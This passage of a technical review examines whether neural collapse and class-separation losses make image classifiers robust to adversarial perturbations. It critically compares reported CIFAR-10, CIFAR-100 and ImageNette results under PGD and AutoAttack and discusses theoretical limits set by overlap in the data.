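Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked collapsed networks in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained an 11-layer VGG and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained for 400 epochs and repeated the training three times from different random starting weights. The main attack was PGD at 8/255, with ten steps on the CIFAR images and five on the larger ImageNette images. As a control, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, which on a CIFAR image has about the same Euclidean length as the largest permitted attack.

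In networks with ordinary training, the features of clean training images collapsed to their class centres, as expected. Adding noise to these images barely disturbed this arrangement, but attacking them with PGD destroyed it and reduced accuracy to zero.

Su and colleagues found no recognisable structure in the features of attacked images when they grouped the images by true label, but the structure returned when they grouped them by the label the network gave them after the attack. The mean feature vector of the images that the network mistook for class $c$ pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean centre of class $c$. They call the deviation very small and give 0.2 radians, or 11.4°, as a reference value. By comparison, two clean centres in a ten-class network are 96.4° apart. However, the attacked features were more spread out than the clean ones, and their means had unequal lengths.

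It isn't obvious that an attack should end up there. PGD only raises the loss on the true label, which could in principle push the features into some empty part of the space. The gradient of that loss with respect to the features suggests why it doesn't:

$$\nabla_h\,\mathrm{CE} = -(1-p_y)\,w_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, w_i$$

At the centre of class $y$ in a perfectly collapsed network, all the wrong classes have equal probability, and the gradient points straight away from that centre. As soon as one wrong class $i$ becomes more likely than the others, it takes most of the remaining probability, and the gradient turns toward $w_i - w_y$, which by the third property is the direction from the centre of $y$ to the centre of $i$. The attack can stop short of the centre of $i$ or overshoot it, which would fit the unequal lengths. This account is approximate because an attacker changes pixels and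 cannot move the features freely.

Untargeted attacks produce some wrong classes more often than others, which complicates the comparison with a simplex. Su and colleagues therefore also ran targeted attacks in a cycle, turning class 1 into class 2, class 2 into class 3 and so on. Every attack succeeded. The means of the attacked features again had the equal angles of a simplex, close to the simplex of the clean features, but their lengths were unequal. The results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette agreed. In attacks with smaller budgets, the damage to the simplex grew steadily with the budget.

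A change too small to notice can move an image's features about as far as replacing the image with a picture of something else would. Even almost perfect separation of the unperturbed features is therefore not enough to make a classifier robust.

A one-dimensional example shows how this is possible. Suppose class A has its training input at 0, class B has its at 1, and the network computes one feature. The feature is −1 for inputs up to 0.04, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from 0.06 onward. Both classes' training features are exactly at their centres, but an attacker can flip A's label by moving the input slightly more than 0.05. If the rise instead runs from 0.49 to 0.51, the training features are the same, but A's input margin is ten times larger. Collapse fixes the features at the training inputs but does not determine where between them the network switches from one class to the other.

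The example also shows why the feature margin cannot rank inputs at full collapse. All training images then have the same feature margin and the same logit margin, however much their input margins differ. Ngnawé and colleagues had already warned that margin consistency might not hold under neural collapse.

### What adversarial training changes

Su and colleagues trained the same architectures adversarially until they correctly labelled every training image, clean or attacked. These networks collapsed too. The class centres of the clean features formed a simplex, as did those of the attacked features, and the angle between each class's clean and attacked centres shrank toward zero. The attacked features remained more spread out than the clean ones. A classifier that picks the nearest centre was also robust on these training images.

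On clean training images, the features of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one can look almost the same, with each class clustered at one corner of a simplex. The networks differ in how far an attacker can move a feature vector from its corner, relative to the distance between corners. In the ordinary network, an attacker can move it close to another class's corner, whereas in the adversarially trained one, PGD finds only points near the original corner.

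Adversarial training can even bring classes closer together. In *Prevalence of simplex compression in adversarial deep neural networks*, Cao, Chen and Liu (2025) report that, across a wide range of models and datasets, it makes the simplex smaller, and that the simplex shrinks further as the perturbation budget in training grows. Like any rescaling of the features, this shrinkage does not affect robustness by itself. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are robust because their classes lie further apart. Suppose the class centres start 10 apart and an attacker can move a feature vector by 12. If adversarial training reduces the distance to 4 and the attacker's reach to 1.5, every image whose features lie at its class centre becomes safe, because the nearest boundary is 2 away.

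Robust networks don't have to collapse, either. Su and colleagues also trained with TRADES, the variant with separate loss terms for accuracy and stability. Both losses went to zero, yet the spread within classes stayed about ten times larger than with standard adversarial training, for both clean and attacked images, and the class means never approached a simplex. TRADES is not a weaker defence, since a TRADES network did better than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues in the AutoAttack results described earlier.

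Robustness therefore doesn't require collapse. The TRADES networks still fitted their training data, so their classes can't have been badly mixed. The result shows only that a class can remain wide. A robust classifier needs every reachable set to stay inside the right class region, and that region can contain far more than one point.

### Where in the network the attack takes hold

The features of an attacked image go wrong gradually as they pass through the network. Su and colleagues computed class centres at successive depths of the networks with ordinary training, then classified images by the nearest centre at each depth. In the early layers, attacked images were grouped as tightly as clean ones, and this method labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly, on both training and test data. That accuracy disappeared toward the output.

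Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, tried to turn this into a defence. They compare an image's features at each depth with the class centres there. If the image doesn't match any class closely enough, they treat it as adversarial and choose its label by a vote across three middle layers. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a 20-step attack at 8/255.

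| Network | Training and method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Ordinary | 92.03% | 4.91% |
| ResNet-20 | Ordinary, with votes from middle layers | 82.77% | 44.17% |
| ResNet-20 | Adversarial | 77.64% | 52.94% |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 92.24% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary, with votes from middle layers | 80.01% | 46.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 78.48% | 50.74% |

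Sun and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks have an inherent robustness. But their attack raised the loss at the output and did not target the middle layers that voted, so it resembles the transferred images in Mustafa and colleagues' tests, which also exploited the weaknesses of a classifier other than the one being tested. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) reports that attacks on early layers mainly fooled early layers, attacks on middle layers fooled middle layers, and neither transferred well to other layers. An early layer may therefore classify attacked images correctly only because nobody has attacked that layer.

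Although the ResNet-20 had collapsed in several of its last layers and the ResNet-18 showed no marked clustering, the ResNet-18 did slightly better under the same attack. Sun and colleagues accept that collapse was not critical to their method.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compares clean and attacked inputs at every layer and finds that the effect of an attack can be concentrated at a few transitions between layers instead of growing evenly. At those transitions, the network magnifies adversarial changes far more than harmless ones such as ordinary image transformations. A separation loss on the last layer's clean features does not penalize these jumps.

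### Whether collapse on training images says anything about new ones

A defender of the overlap argument could reply that collapse happens only on the training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) defines collapse separately for training data and new data. On training data, collapse means that the features of each class converge to one point. On new data, strong collapse means that the features of every input converge to the point of its correct class, while weak collapse means that they converge to any one of the $C$ points, right or wrong. Strong collapse is unrealistic because it would have to hold for training sets of every size, so even a network trained on ten images would have to give every input the best possible label.

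In their experiments on five datasets, test features within a class stayed much more spread out than training features, and their spread never became negligible. As the number of CIFAR-10 training images rose from 12,500 to 50,000, test features became more compact, while training features were less collapsed by the time training stopped.

Su and colleagues attacked training images as well as test images. The features of the training images had collapsed, yet the attacks succeeded on all of them. If test features of different classes still intermix, attackers may exploit that. This could explain why some test images are easy to attack, but not why the attacks on training images succeeded.

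Collapse on test data wouldn't guarantee robustness either. To show that the weak version of this collapse is possible, Hui and colleagues describe a modified network whose last features encode the original network's decision, with a 1 for the chosen class and zeros elsewhere. Every input then has one of $C$ equally spaced feature vectors. But the modified network gives every input, including those an attacker has changed, the same label as the original network, so the input margins are unchanged. PGD on the new features would fail because their gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker could still craft images on the original network, and any that fooled it would also fool the modified one. If the original network makes no errors on clean inputs, as with the pixel-adding classifier of Fawzi and colleagues, even the strong version holds, and the input margin can still be tiny.

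The gap between training and test data matters more for the positive result about adversarial training. Su and colleagues found that test features collapsed even less in robust networks than in ordinary ones. After 400 epochs, the robust networks labelled fewer than 40% of attacked test images correctly, and the features of the attacked test images formed no simplex. The matching simplices therefore appear only for training images, and the network's control over reachable sets carries over only partly to new images.

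### Disagreement about the best shape for features

Some researchers still treat collapse as a target. *3D-ANC* (2025), a defence for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, pushes the class centres toward equal angles, aiming to make the features harder to confuse under attack. *CCAR* (2026) argues that ordinary collapse produces the wrong geometry because it spreads the information about each class across all the feature dimensions. Its training penalty favours a block structure, which is supposed to leave nearly empty regions that can absorb a perturbation. However, the distances between the class centres can be the same in both geometries. If each class has its own block of features and the means have equal length, the means are orthogonal, like the fixed centres of Xu and colleagues, and so also form a regular simplex. Any advantage of the block structure would then have to come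 from how the features respond to perturbations.

*Isometric representations in neural networks improve robustness* takes nearly the opposite approach to collapse. It adds a loss term that preserves distances between examples of the same class, and tests the effect on small MNIST networks. Preserving these distances limits how much the network stretches the space around its training examples, which compactness and equal angles cannot do.

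Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, argue that networks are easy to fool because they compress features. They compare networks with the best possible classifier for the same task and show that the smallest change that fools a network can be as little as $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the change the best classifier would withstand, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that factor is about 1/55. The pixel-adding classifier of Fawzi and colleagues is a small example, since it compresses each image to a single number and tolerates much smaller changes than a classifier that keeps track of the line's direction.

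## Adding a separation term to adversarial training

A separation loss on its own moves the features of clean images but does not limit the size of the reachable set, which contains the features an attacker can produce by perturbing an image. Adversarial training supplies images perturbed by PGD, whose features usually lie on the side of the reachable set nearest a rival class. Training can reduce a loss that pulls these features back toward their own class by moving the classes apart or by shrinking the reachable set. Either change raises the ratio of the margin between classes to the radius of the reachable set.

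The loss still covers only the one point of each reachable set that the attack happened to find. Plain adversarial training already acts on that point through the cross-entropy, so we need to establish how much the extra term adds.

### One training step with a triplet term

Mao and colleagues add the triplet loss to adversarial training and apply it to the features just before the final layer. One step goes as follows:

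1. Take a batch of images and draw a second clean image of the same class for each, the positive $x_p$.
2. Run PGD on each image in the batch, raising the ordinary cross-entropy. The altered image $x_a'$ is the anchor.
3. Draw a pool of further clean images (500 for CIFAR-10). For each anchor, pick the image of another class whose features are nearest, the negative $x_n$.
4. Update the weights to lower the combined loss.

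With $h$ for the features, that loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x_a', y) + \lambda_1 \max\big(0,\ D(x_a', x_p) - D(x_a', x_n) + \alpha\big) + \lambda_2 \big(\|h(x_a')\| + \|h(x_p)\| + \|h(x_n)\|\big)$$

where $D$ is one minus the absolute cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. On CIFAR-10, $\lambda_1 = 2$, $\alpha = 0.03$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.001$. Since $D$ depends only on angles, the network cannot lower the triplet term by scaling up its features.

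Suppose the feature vectors lie in a plane, with the positive at 0°, the negative at 75° and the unaltered image at 20°. A triplet loss on clean images would be zero, because the image is much closer to the positive ($D = 0.06$) than to the negative ($D = 0.43$). If PGD turns the image's features to 40°, its distances to the positive and negative become 0.23 and 0.18, and the triplet term rises to 0.08, so the triple now contributes to training.

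Using the nearest negative instead of a random one raised accuracy under PGD with 20 random restarts from 45.55% to 50.03%. Plain adversarial training reached 45.21%, only slightly less than training with a random negative. Searching a pool of 2,000 images for the negative more than tripled the length of a training step without improving robustness over a pool of 250.

Mao and colleagues also measured how far attacks move CIFAR-10 images in feature space. They divided the average distance from attacked images to clean images of their own class by the average distance among those clean images, so a ratio near 1 means the attack hardly moves the features. The ratio was 3.60 for an undefended network, 1.34 after plain adversarial training and 1.19 with the triplet term, so most of the reduction came from adversarial training. The ratio is a poor predictor of robustness. Adversarial logit pairing,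 which trains a network to give an image and its attacked version similar logits, had a ratio of 2.31 but was slightly more accurate under attack than plain adversarial training.

### What survived AutoAttack

Croce and Hein tested two separation methods with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The table also includes two networks trained without a separation term. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for all networks except TRADES, which uses a slightly smaller budget of 0.031.

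| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Reported under attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| With triplet term | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.21% | 50.03% | 47.41% |
| With Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | ResNet-32 | 80.89% | 55.0% | 43.48% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |

The triplet network has the same architecture as the plain one and still leads it by 3.4 points. It lost only a few points under the stronger attack, unlike networks trained with a separation loss alone.

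It is less clear that the triplet term accounts for the whole lead. The baseline in Mao and colleagues' table has a clean accuracy of 87.14%, the same as the released network of Mądry and colleagues that Croce and Hein tested. It is probably the same network, in which case it wasn't trained alongside the triplet network. Mao and colleagues cut the learning rate at 50,000 steps and stopped at 55,000. Robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, so stopping at the right time can raise it by itself. TRADES reached 53.08% robust accuracy on the same architecture without pushing classes apart.

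The Max-Mahalanobis comparison isn't matched, because a ResNet-32 is a far smaller network than a WideResNet-34-10. Coming within 0.6 points of the larger network could mean that the loss helps, but the table lacks the fair comparison, a ResNet-32 with plain adversarial training. The robustness did come from adversarial training, since a deeper network trained with the same loss but without adversarial training kept 0.00% accuracy under attack. The earlier problem with the logits also persisted in milder form. Automatic PGD on cross-entropy left 57.07% accuracy, 13.6 points more than the strongest single attack left, whereas that gap was half a point for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

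### Contrastive terms

Contrastive versions compare each attacked image with the whole batch instead of a single positive and negative. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, use

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \log \frac{e^{z' \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a} e^{z' \cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

where $z'$ is the attacked image's feature vector after a small extra network and rescaling to length 1, $P$ contains the clean images of its class, and the sum in the denominator runs over all clean images in the batch. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss favours the nearest ones. With $\tau = 0.1$, one positive at a cosine of 0.8 and one negative at 0.7, the loss is 0.31. If an attack changes the cosines to 0.6 and 0.9, it is 3.05.

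Unlike the triplet method, Park and colleagues' method uses PGD to increase the contrastive loss instead of the cross-entropy. Training therefore uses the point in each reachable set that is farthest from its class, as measured by the contrastive loss. After training the feature extractor this way, they fit the final layer on adversarial examples.

They report 52.05% accuracy under AutoAttack and 91.01% clean accuracy with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. However, their baseline for plain adversarial training is only 38.15%, while two other groups whose results appear below get about 48% from the same architecture. Measured against those results, the lead shrinks from 14 points to about four. There are also signs that the attacks were not working well. The network's accuracy rose when PGD took more steps, and an attack on the contrastive loss fooled the network on 29% of the images, compared with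 42% for ordinary PGD.

Their separation measurements are still useful. They computed the smallest distance in feature space between a training image of one class and a test image of another.

| Training | Distance, clean test images | Distance, attacked test images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, clean images only | 3.55 | 1.45 | 0.02% |
| Adversarial, no contrastive term | 0.97 | 1.48 | 38.15% |
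| Adversarial Feature Alignment | 3.67 | 3.26 | 52.05% |

The two contrastive networks separate clean images almost equally well, but one of them has no robustness. Their distances do differ when measured on attacked images, as the argument about reachable sets predicts. However, the first and second networks have nearly the same distance under attack and very different robustness. The minimum distance may be a bad statistic, because it depends on a single pair out of millions.

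Park and colleagues got their least encouraging result in their best-controlled experiment. They combined their contrastive loss with TRADES and trained a WideResNet-28-10 with a million synthetic images, following a recipe by Wang and colleagues. At the same batch size and number of epochs, accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.07% with the recipe alone and 62.94% with the contrastive term, while clean accuracy rose from 90.91% to 91.79%.

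Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Feature Separability*, also use a softmax over similarities, with separate weights for an image's similarity to its own attacked version and its similarity to the rest of its class. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they report accuracy under AutoAttack 1.7 points higher than plain adversarial training and 0.71 points higher than TRADES. They used held-out images to choose when to stop training each method, including the baselines, so one of the doubts about the triplet result does not apply here.

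Sometimes the separation term has almost no weight in the loss. In *MOREL* (Hotegni and Peitz, 2024), the robustness loss is a term that aligns clean and attacked features plus $10^{-5}$ times a contrastive term. This loss has a weight of 0.1, against 0.9 for the classification loss, so the contrastive term has a weight of about one in a million. With MART (a relative of TRADES that gives extra weight to misclassified images) as the classification loss, MOREL raised accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 from 57.27% to 57.56% at the best checkpoint and from 52.91% to 56.59% at the end of training, so it mainly reduced the late decline. The alignment term or the batch size of 8 is more likely to have caused this than such a small contrastive term.

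*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (2019), an earlier variant, applies the triplet loss to the last layer's output and measures distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. The network can increase that distance just by scaling up its logits, a loophole that Mao and colleagues closed.

### Prototypes that attacked images cannot move

If class centres are updated on attacked images, they drift toward the wrong classes along with the images' features. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* by updating the centres only on clean images. Their method, Adv-DPNP, is an adversarial version of the DPNP loss and uses both clean and attacked images to update the feature extractor.

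The loss averages the same objective over the clean image and the attacked image. This objective is the cross-entropy plus the squared distance from the image's features to the centre of the correct class. Another term, taken from TRADES, penalises differences between the output probabilities for the two images. The loss keeps only one of DPNP's two separation terms, the one that pushes each class centre away from the nearest other centre.

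Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained all their comparison networks themselves, using a ResNet-18 and the same training schedule. The spread ratio in the table is the reciprocal of Fisher's criterion, so a lower ratio means the classes are better separated. AT-HE, which adds an angular margin to adversarial training, is also a separation method.

| Training, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Spread ratio, clean | Spread ratio, attacked | Smallest angle between centres |
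|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.39% | 0.0% | 0.029 | 0.597 | 75.5° |
| Adversarial | 83.78% | 48.20% | 0.082 | 0.161 | 64.9° |
| AT-HE | 80.28% | 47.29% | 0.139 | 0.271 | 73.2° |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 49.00% | 0.156 | 0.254 | 74.1° |
| MART | 79.60% | 48.18% | 0.099 | 0.189 | 58.5° |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 49.18% | 0.059 | 0.084 | 94.5° |

Adv-DPNP's class centres are within two degrees of the best possible arrangement for ten classes, and its features for attacked images are about three times as well separated as those of TRADES. But its accuracy under AutoAttack is only 0.18 percentage points higher than TRADES's, or 18 images out of 10,000. This difference could be due to chance. If two equally accurate networks disagree on 1,000 images, their scores typically differ by about 32 images.

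TRADES counts against the idea that separation drives robustness. Its features are less well separated than those of plain adversarial training, on both clean and attacked inputs, yet it is more robust. On CIFAR-100, Adv-DPNP again has the best separation among the robust networks on every measure, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 25.39%, below AT-HE at 25.73% and MART at 25.61%.

The clearer benefit is in clean accuracy, which rose by 0.85 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.78 on CIFAR-100 over the best adversarially trained baseline. Even this gain cannot be attributed to any one change from the table, because the loss changes several things at once (clean images in the objective, the TRADES term, the protected centres and the push).

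### Nearest-neighbour projection removal

In *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (2025; journal version 2026), Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues start from the overlap argument. They hold that adversarially trained networks remain vulnerable because an image's representation shares a component with that of its nearest neighbour from another class. They therefore find that neighbour within the batch, subtract the shared component and compute the loss on what remains, for both the clean and the attacked image.

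The printed formula does something else. With $z$ for the image's logit vector and $z^*$ for the neighbour's, it is

$$\tilde z = z - \lambda \frac{\langle z, z^* \rangle}{\|z\|^2}\, z$$

Everything subtracted is a multiple of $z$ itself, so the formula simplifies to

$$\tilde z = (1 - \lambda s)\, z, \qquad s = \frac{\langle z, z^* \rangle}{\|z\|^2}$$

This is the image's own logit vector times a number. Removing the component along the neighbour would require subtracting a multiple of $z^*$:

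$$z - \frac{\langle z, z^* \rangle}{\|z^*\|^2}\, z^*$$

If $z = (4, 2)$ and $z^* = (1, 3)$, their inner product is 10 and $\|z\|^2 = 20$, so $s = 0.5$. At full strength ($\lambda = 1$), the printed formula gives $(2, 1)$, which points in the same direction as $z$ and still has an inner product of 5 with the neighbour $z^*$. The true projection gives $(3, -1)$, whose inner product with $z^*$ is zero.

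Multiplying the logits by a positive factor leaves the predicted class unchanged. The factor acts like a temperature, the constant that divides logits to make probabilities softer or sharper, except that each example gets its own. The experiments use $\lambda = 0.001$, so the logits in the example become $(3.998, 1.999)$, and if the first class is the true one, the cross-entropy rises from 0.1269 to 0.1270. Even the true projection would have almost no effect with such a small $\lambda$.

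The formula does have a slight separating effect through its gradient, because $s$ depends on $z$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\tilde z$, the gradient with respect to $z$ is

$$(1 - \lambda s)\, g \;-\; \lambda\, \frac{\langle g, z \rangle}{\|z\|^2}\,(z^* - 2s z)$$

For a confidently correct example, $\langle g, z \rangle$ is negative, and a training step moves $z$ slightly away from $z^*$. When the true class's logit is below the probability-weighted average of the logits, as happens with badly misclassified examples, $\langle g, z \rangle$ is positive and the step moves $z$ toward $z^*$. If the two logit vectors have similar lengths, the component along $z^*$ is at most about a thousandth the size of the ordinary gradient.

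Singh and colleagues also give a proof that the correction lowers the Lipschitz constant of the last layer. The proof treats the multiplication as a smaller weight matrix, but the factor differs between examples, so no single matrix has this effect. Finding a neighbour from another class also requires the image's label, which isn't available after training. A uniformly smaller matrix wouldn't help either, because rescaling the logits doesn't change the certified radius.

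### The results of projection removal

This table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18s under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Squeeze Training penalises the difference between the most and least harmful changes within that budget. SCARL aligns image features with text embeddings of the class names.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | TRADES | MART | SCARL | Squeeze Training | Projection removal |
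|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.63% | 49.37% | 47.49% | 50.45% | 50.50% | 49.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.60% | 24.71% | 25.13% | 25.82% | 25.61% | 26.31% |
| SVHN | 45.96% | 49.51% | 44.98% | not reported | 50.54% | 48.35% |

Singh and colleagues built their method on MART, which it beat on all three datasets, by 1.65, 1.18 and 3.37 points. It beat every baseline only on CIFAR-100. With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, it reached 51.33%, close to MART's 51.10% and behind TRADES (52.94%) and Squeeze Training (53.54%). It ranked first on CIFAR-10 with both architectures under 20-step PGD, so this weaker attack makes the method look better than it is. On TinyImageNet, where they report only PGD, the larger network scored 26.53% against MART's 26.82% and lost four points of clean accuracy.

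Class separation increased on attacked CIFAR-100 images, with Fisher's ratio rising from 0.13 to 0.46 and the silhouette score from −0.008 to 0.009. A silhouette score this close to zero means the classes still overlap heavily. If the comparison network was MART, Fisher's ratio was three and a half times as high and robust accuracy was 1.18 points higher.

If the code matches the paper, something other than the removal of a component must explain the gain over MART. One possible explanation is that Singh and colleagues took the baselines from earlier publications, so their own training run differs from the MART run in more than the correction. The printed objective also differs from MART's. It is the cross-entropy on attacked images plus six times the cross-entropy on clean ones (four times on CIFAR-100), and it's unclear how the two objectives fit together.

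Their test of $\lambda$ also supports this. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD stayed between 54.14% and 54.82% as $\lambda$ varied from 0.0001 to 0.1. The correction is tiny at the smallest $\lambda$, and even the lowest accuracy in this range is above the 54.02% they list for MART.

Ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the rest. On CIFAR-100, the network scored 31.55% under 20 steps of PGD and 32.34% under 100 steps, though a longer attack should lower accuracy at least as much. This 0.79-point difference is larger than the lead over SCARL. The code may also implement a real projection, perhaps with a different scale, in which case the formula is wrong and the intended explanation could be correct.

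### Data and model size

The next table compares the separation results with other ways to raise AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. Some rows are less well matched than others, particularly the extra-data row, which compares different architectures.

| Change | Network | Before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet term (Mao and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 44.04% → 47.41% |
| Projection removal, against MART (Singh and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 47.49% → 49.14% |
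| Adv-DPNP, against TRADES (Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 49.00% → 49.18% |
| Contrastive term with synthetic images (Park and colleagues) | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.07% → 62.94% |
| Larger network, TRADES (Singh and colleagues) | ResNet-18 to WideResNet-34-10 | 49.37% → 52.94% |
| Extra unlabelled photographs, against TRADES (Croce and Hein) | WideResNet-34-10 to 28-10 | 53.08% → 59.53% |

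A larger network improves robust accuracy about as much as the most successful separation term, and extra images improve it about twice as much. With the million synthetic images, a WideResNet-28-10 reaches 63%, about ten points above TRADES on a slightly deeper network without them. The best CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison of RobustBench models reaches 75.3%, more than 20 points above any separation method trained without extra images.

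Separation terms also seem to help less as the baseline improves. The triplet term added 3.4 points to a network at 44%, while the contrastive term added nothing to one at 63%. This evidence is weak because the two terms differ, but it is consistent with stronger training already providing the benefit of a separation term.

### What a controlled test would need

The baseline and the modified network would have to use the same architecture, images, training attack, schedule and rule for choosing a checkpoint, and differ only in the weight on the separation term. Each setting would need several runs from different random starting weights, since many of the gains above are below one point. The tests would have to include at least AutoAttack and an attack that steers features toward other classes, like the one that broke the Max-Mahalanobis loss.

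A placebo control would also help. For projection removal, it could use a fixed temperature of 1.001, or a neighbour from the same class instead of a different one. If either works as well as the original method, the classes' proximity does not explain the gain. For the triplet loss, the control could keep the pull toward the positive and drop the push from the negative. Mao and colleagues' random negatives come closest to such a control, and their failure under the strongest attack is the best evidence so far that the identity of the negative matters.

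A separation statistic averaged over a class can improve even if the images that an attacker can flip do not move. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which adds a contrastive loss to the training of small synthetic datasets, ranks images by the logit gap that remains after an attack. Robust accuracy depends on whether that gap stays positive, so the distribution of gaps near zero is more informative than Fisher's ratio.

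A separation term on attacked features can both widen the margin between classes and shrink the set of features an attacker can reach, and the hardest part is telling these effects apart. An experiment would have to measure the distance between classes and how far an attacker can move the features, using the same images throughout training. It could then use a penalty to keep the attacker's reach constant while the separation term increases the distance between classes. If robust accuracy still rose, separation would be the cause. If it rose only when the reachable set was allowed to shrink, the term would be acting as a stability penalty, which TRADES applies more directly.

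## When classes share features or overlap in the data

No training method can make a classifier robust on two differently labelled images if an attacker can turn both into the same third image. The overlap is in the data, so no feature extractor can remove it. An attacker who can move each image by at most $\epsilon$ in $\ell_\infty$ distance can do this only if the two images are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. To check whether standard image sets contain such pairs, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label.

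| Dataset | Usual budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

No two images from different classes come close to colliding, except for a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet classes). So the networks, not the images, cause the near-collisions in feature space described earlier.

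Yang and colleagues also prove that if all images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust up to $r$. This classifier returns the class of the nearest image. An attack smaller than $r$ leaves an image less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other. But the proof assumes that the classifier can compare its input with every image a class could contain. A classifier that uses only the training images could still fail, because a new photograph of a cat may be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat.

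### Changing the overlap on purpose

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) built three datasets with different distances between classes and trained a ResNet-50 on each. Each dataset had 11 classes with 1,000 training images per class. In the first, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same photographs, so two images of one class often differed more than two images of different classes. The second used ordinary ImageNet categories. The third consisted of random noise, with pixel values from a different brightness band for each class (0 to 23 for the first, 24 to 47 for the second and so on). The brightness-band classifier was the most robust and the editing-style classifier was the least. Robustness fell when the researchers made the bands overlap, and fell further as the overlap grew.

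The researchers used a weak attack, FGSM, because a strong one might have hidden the differences. The experiment with bands is also a less direct test than it looks, because bands can overlap without the classes overlapping. If each band became twice as wide but kept its centre, an image's average brightness would still barely vary within a class, because each image contains so many pixels, and the averages of neighbouring classes would remain 24 levels apart. A classifier that averaged the pixels would withstand a change of almost 12 levels per pixel. If the bands widened in this way, the network lost robustness that the data still allowed.

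### When perturbed classes do overlap

If the classes are close enough to overlap, the best possible robust accuracy is below 100%. Suppose inputs are single numbers from two equally common classes, normally distributed around −2 and 2 with standard deviation 1. The best classifier puts its boundary at zero and is right 97.7% of the time. If an attacker can shift each input by up to 1, the best possible accuracy falls to 84.1%. If the attacker can shift each input by up to 2, it falls to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

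*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives such limits for any two classes from an optimal matching between the examples of one class and those of the other. It shows that a linear classifier reaches the limit for Gaussian classes like these. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) extends the approach to cross-entropy loss. If an attacker can make two equally likely examples from different classes identical, their average loss under attack is at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

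*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) analyses an effect that arises only with more than two classes. Suppose three equally likely inputs, one from each class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1. Any two can be moved to the same point once the Euclidean perturbation budget reaches 0.5, but all three can be moved to the same point only once it reaches about 0.58. Between these budgets, a classifier with fixed labels can protect only one of the three inputs, while one that picks at random between the two classes that could have produced a perturbed input is right half the time. Once all three inputs can reach the same point, no classifier can be right more than a third of the time.

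Such three-way collisions hardly mattered for real images. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found three million of them, but including them left the lower bound on the error unchanged. At budgets of 1 and 2 the bound is zero, while the best certified networks in their comparison had error rates of 60% and 80% respectively. This comparison is harsh, because a classifier can reach the bound by memorising a fixed set of images. But a network trained with TRADES also had an error of about 60% on a three-class CIFAR-10 problem (planes, birds and ships) at a budget where the lowest possible error was near zero, and the researchers concluded that robust training has difficulty fitting even its training data.

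### Robust classifiers that training cannot find

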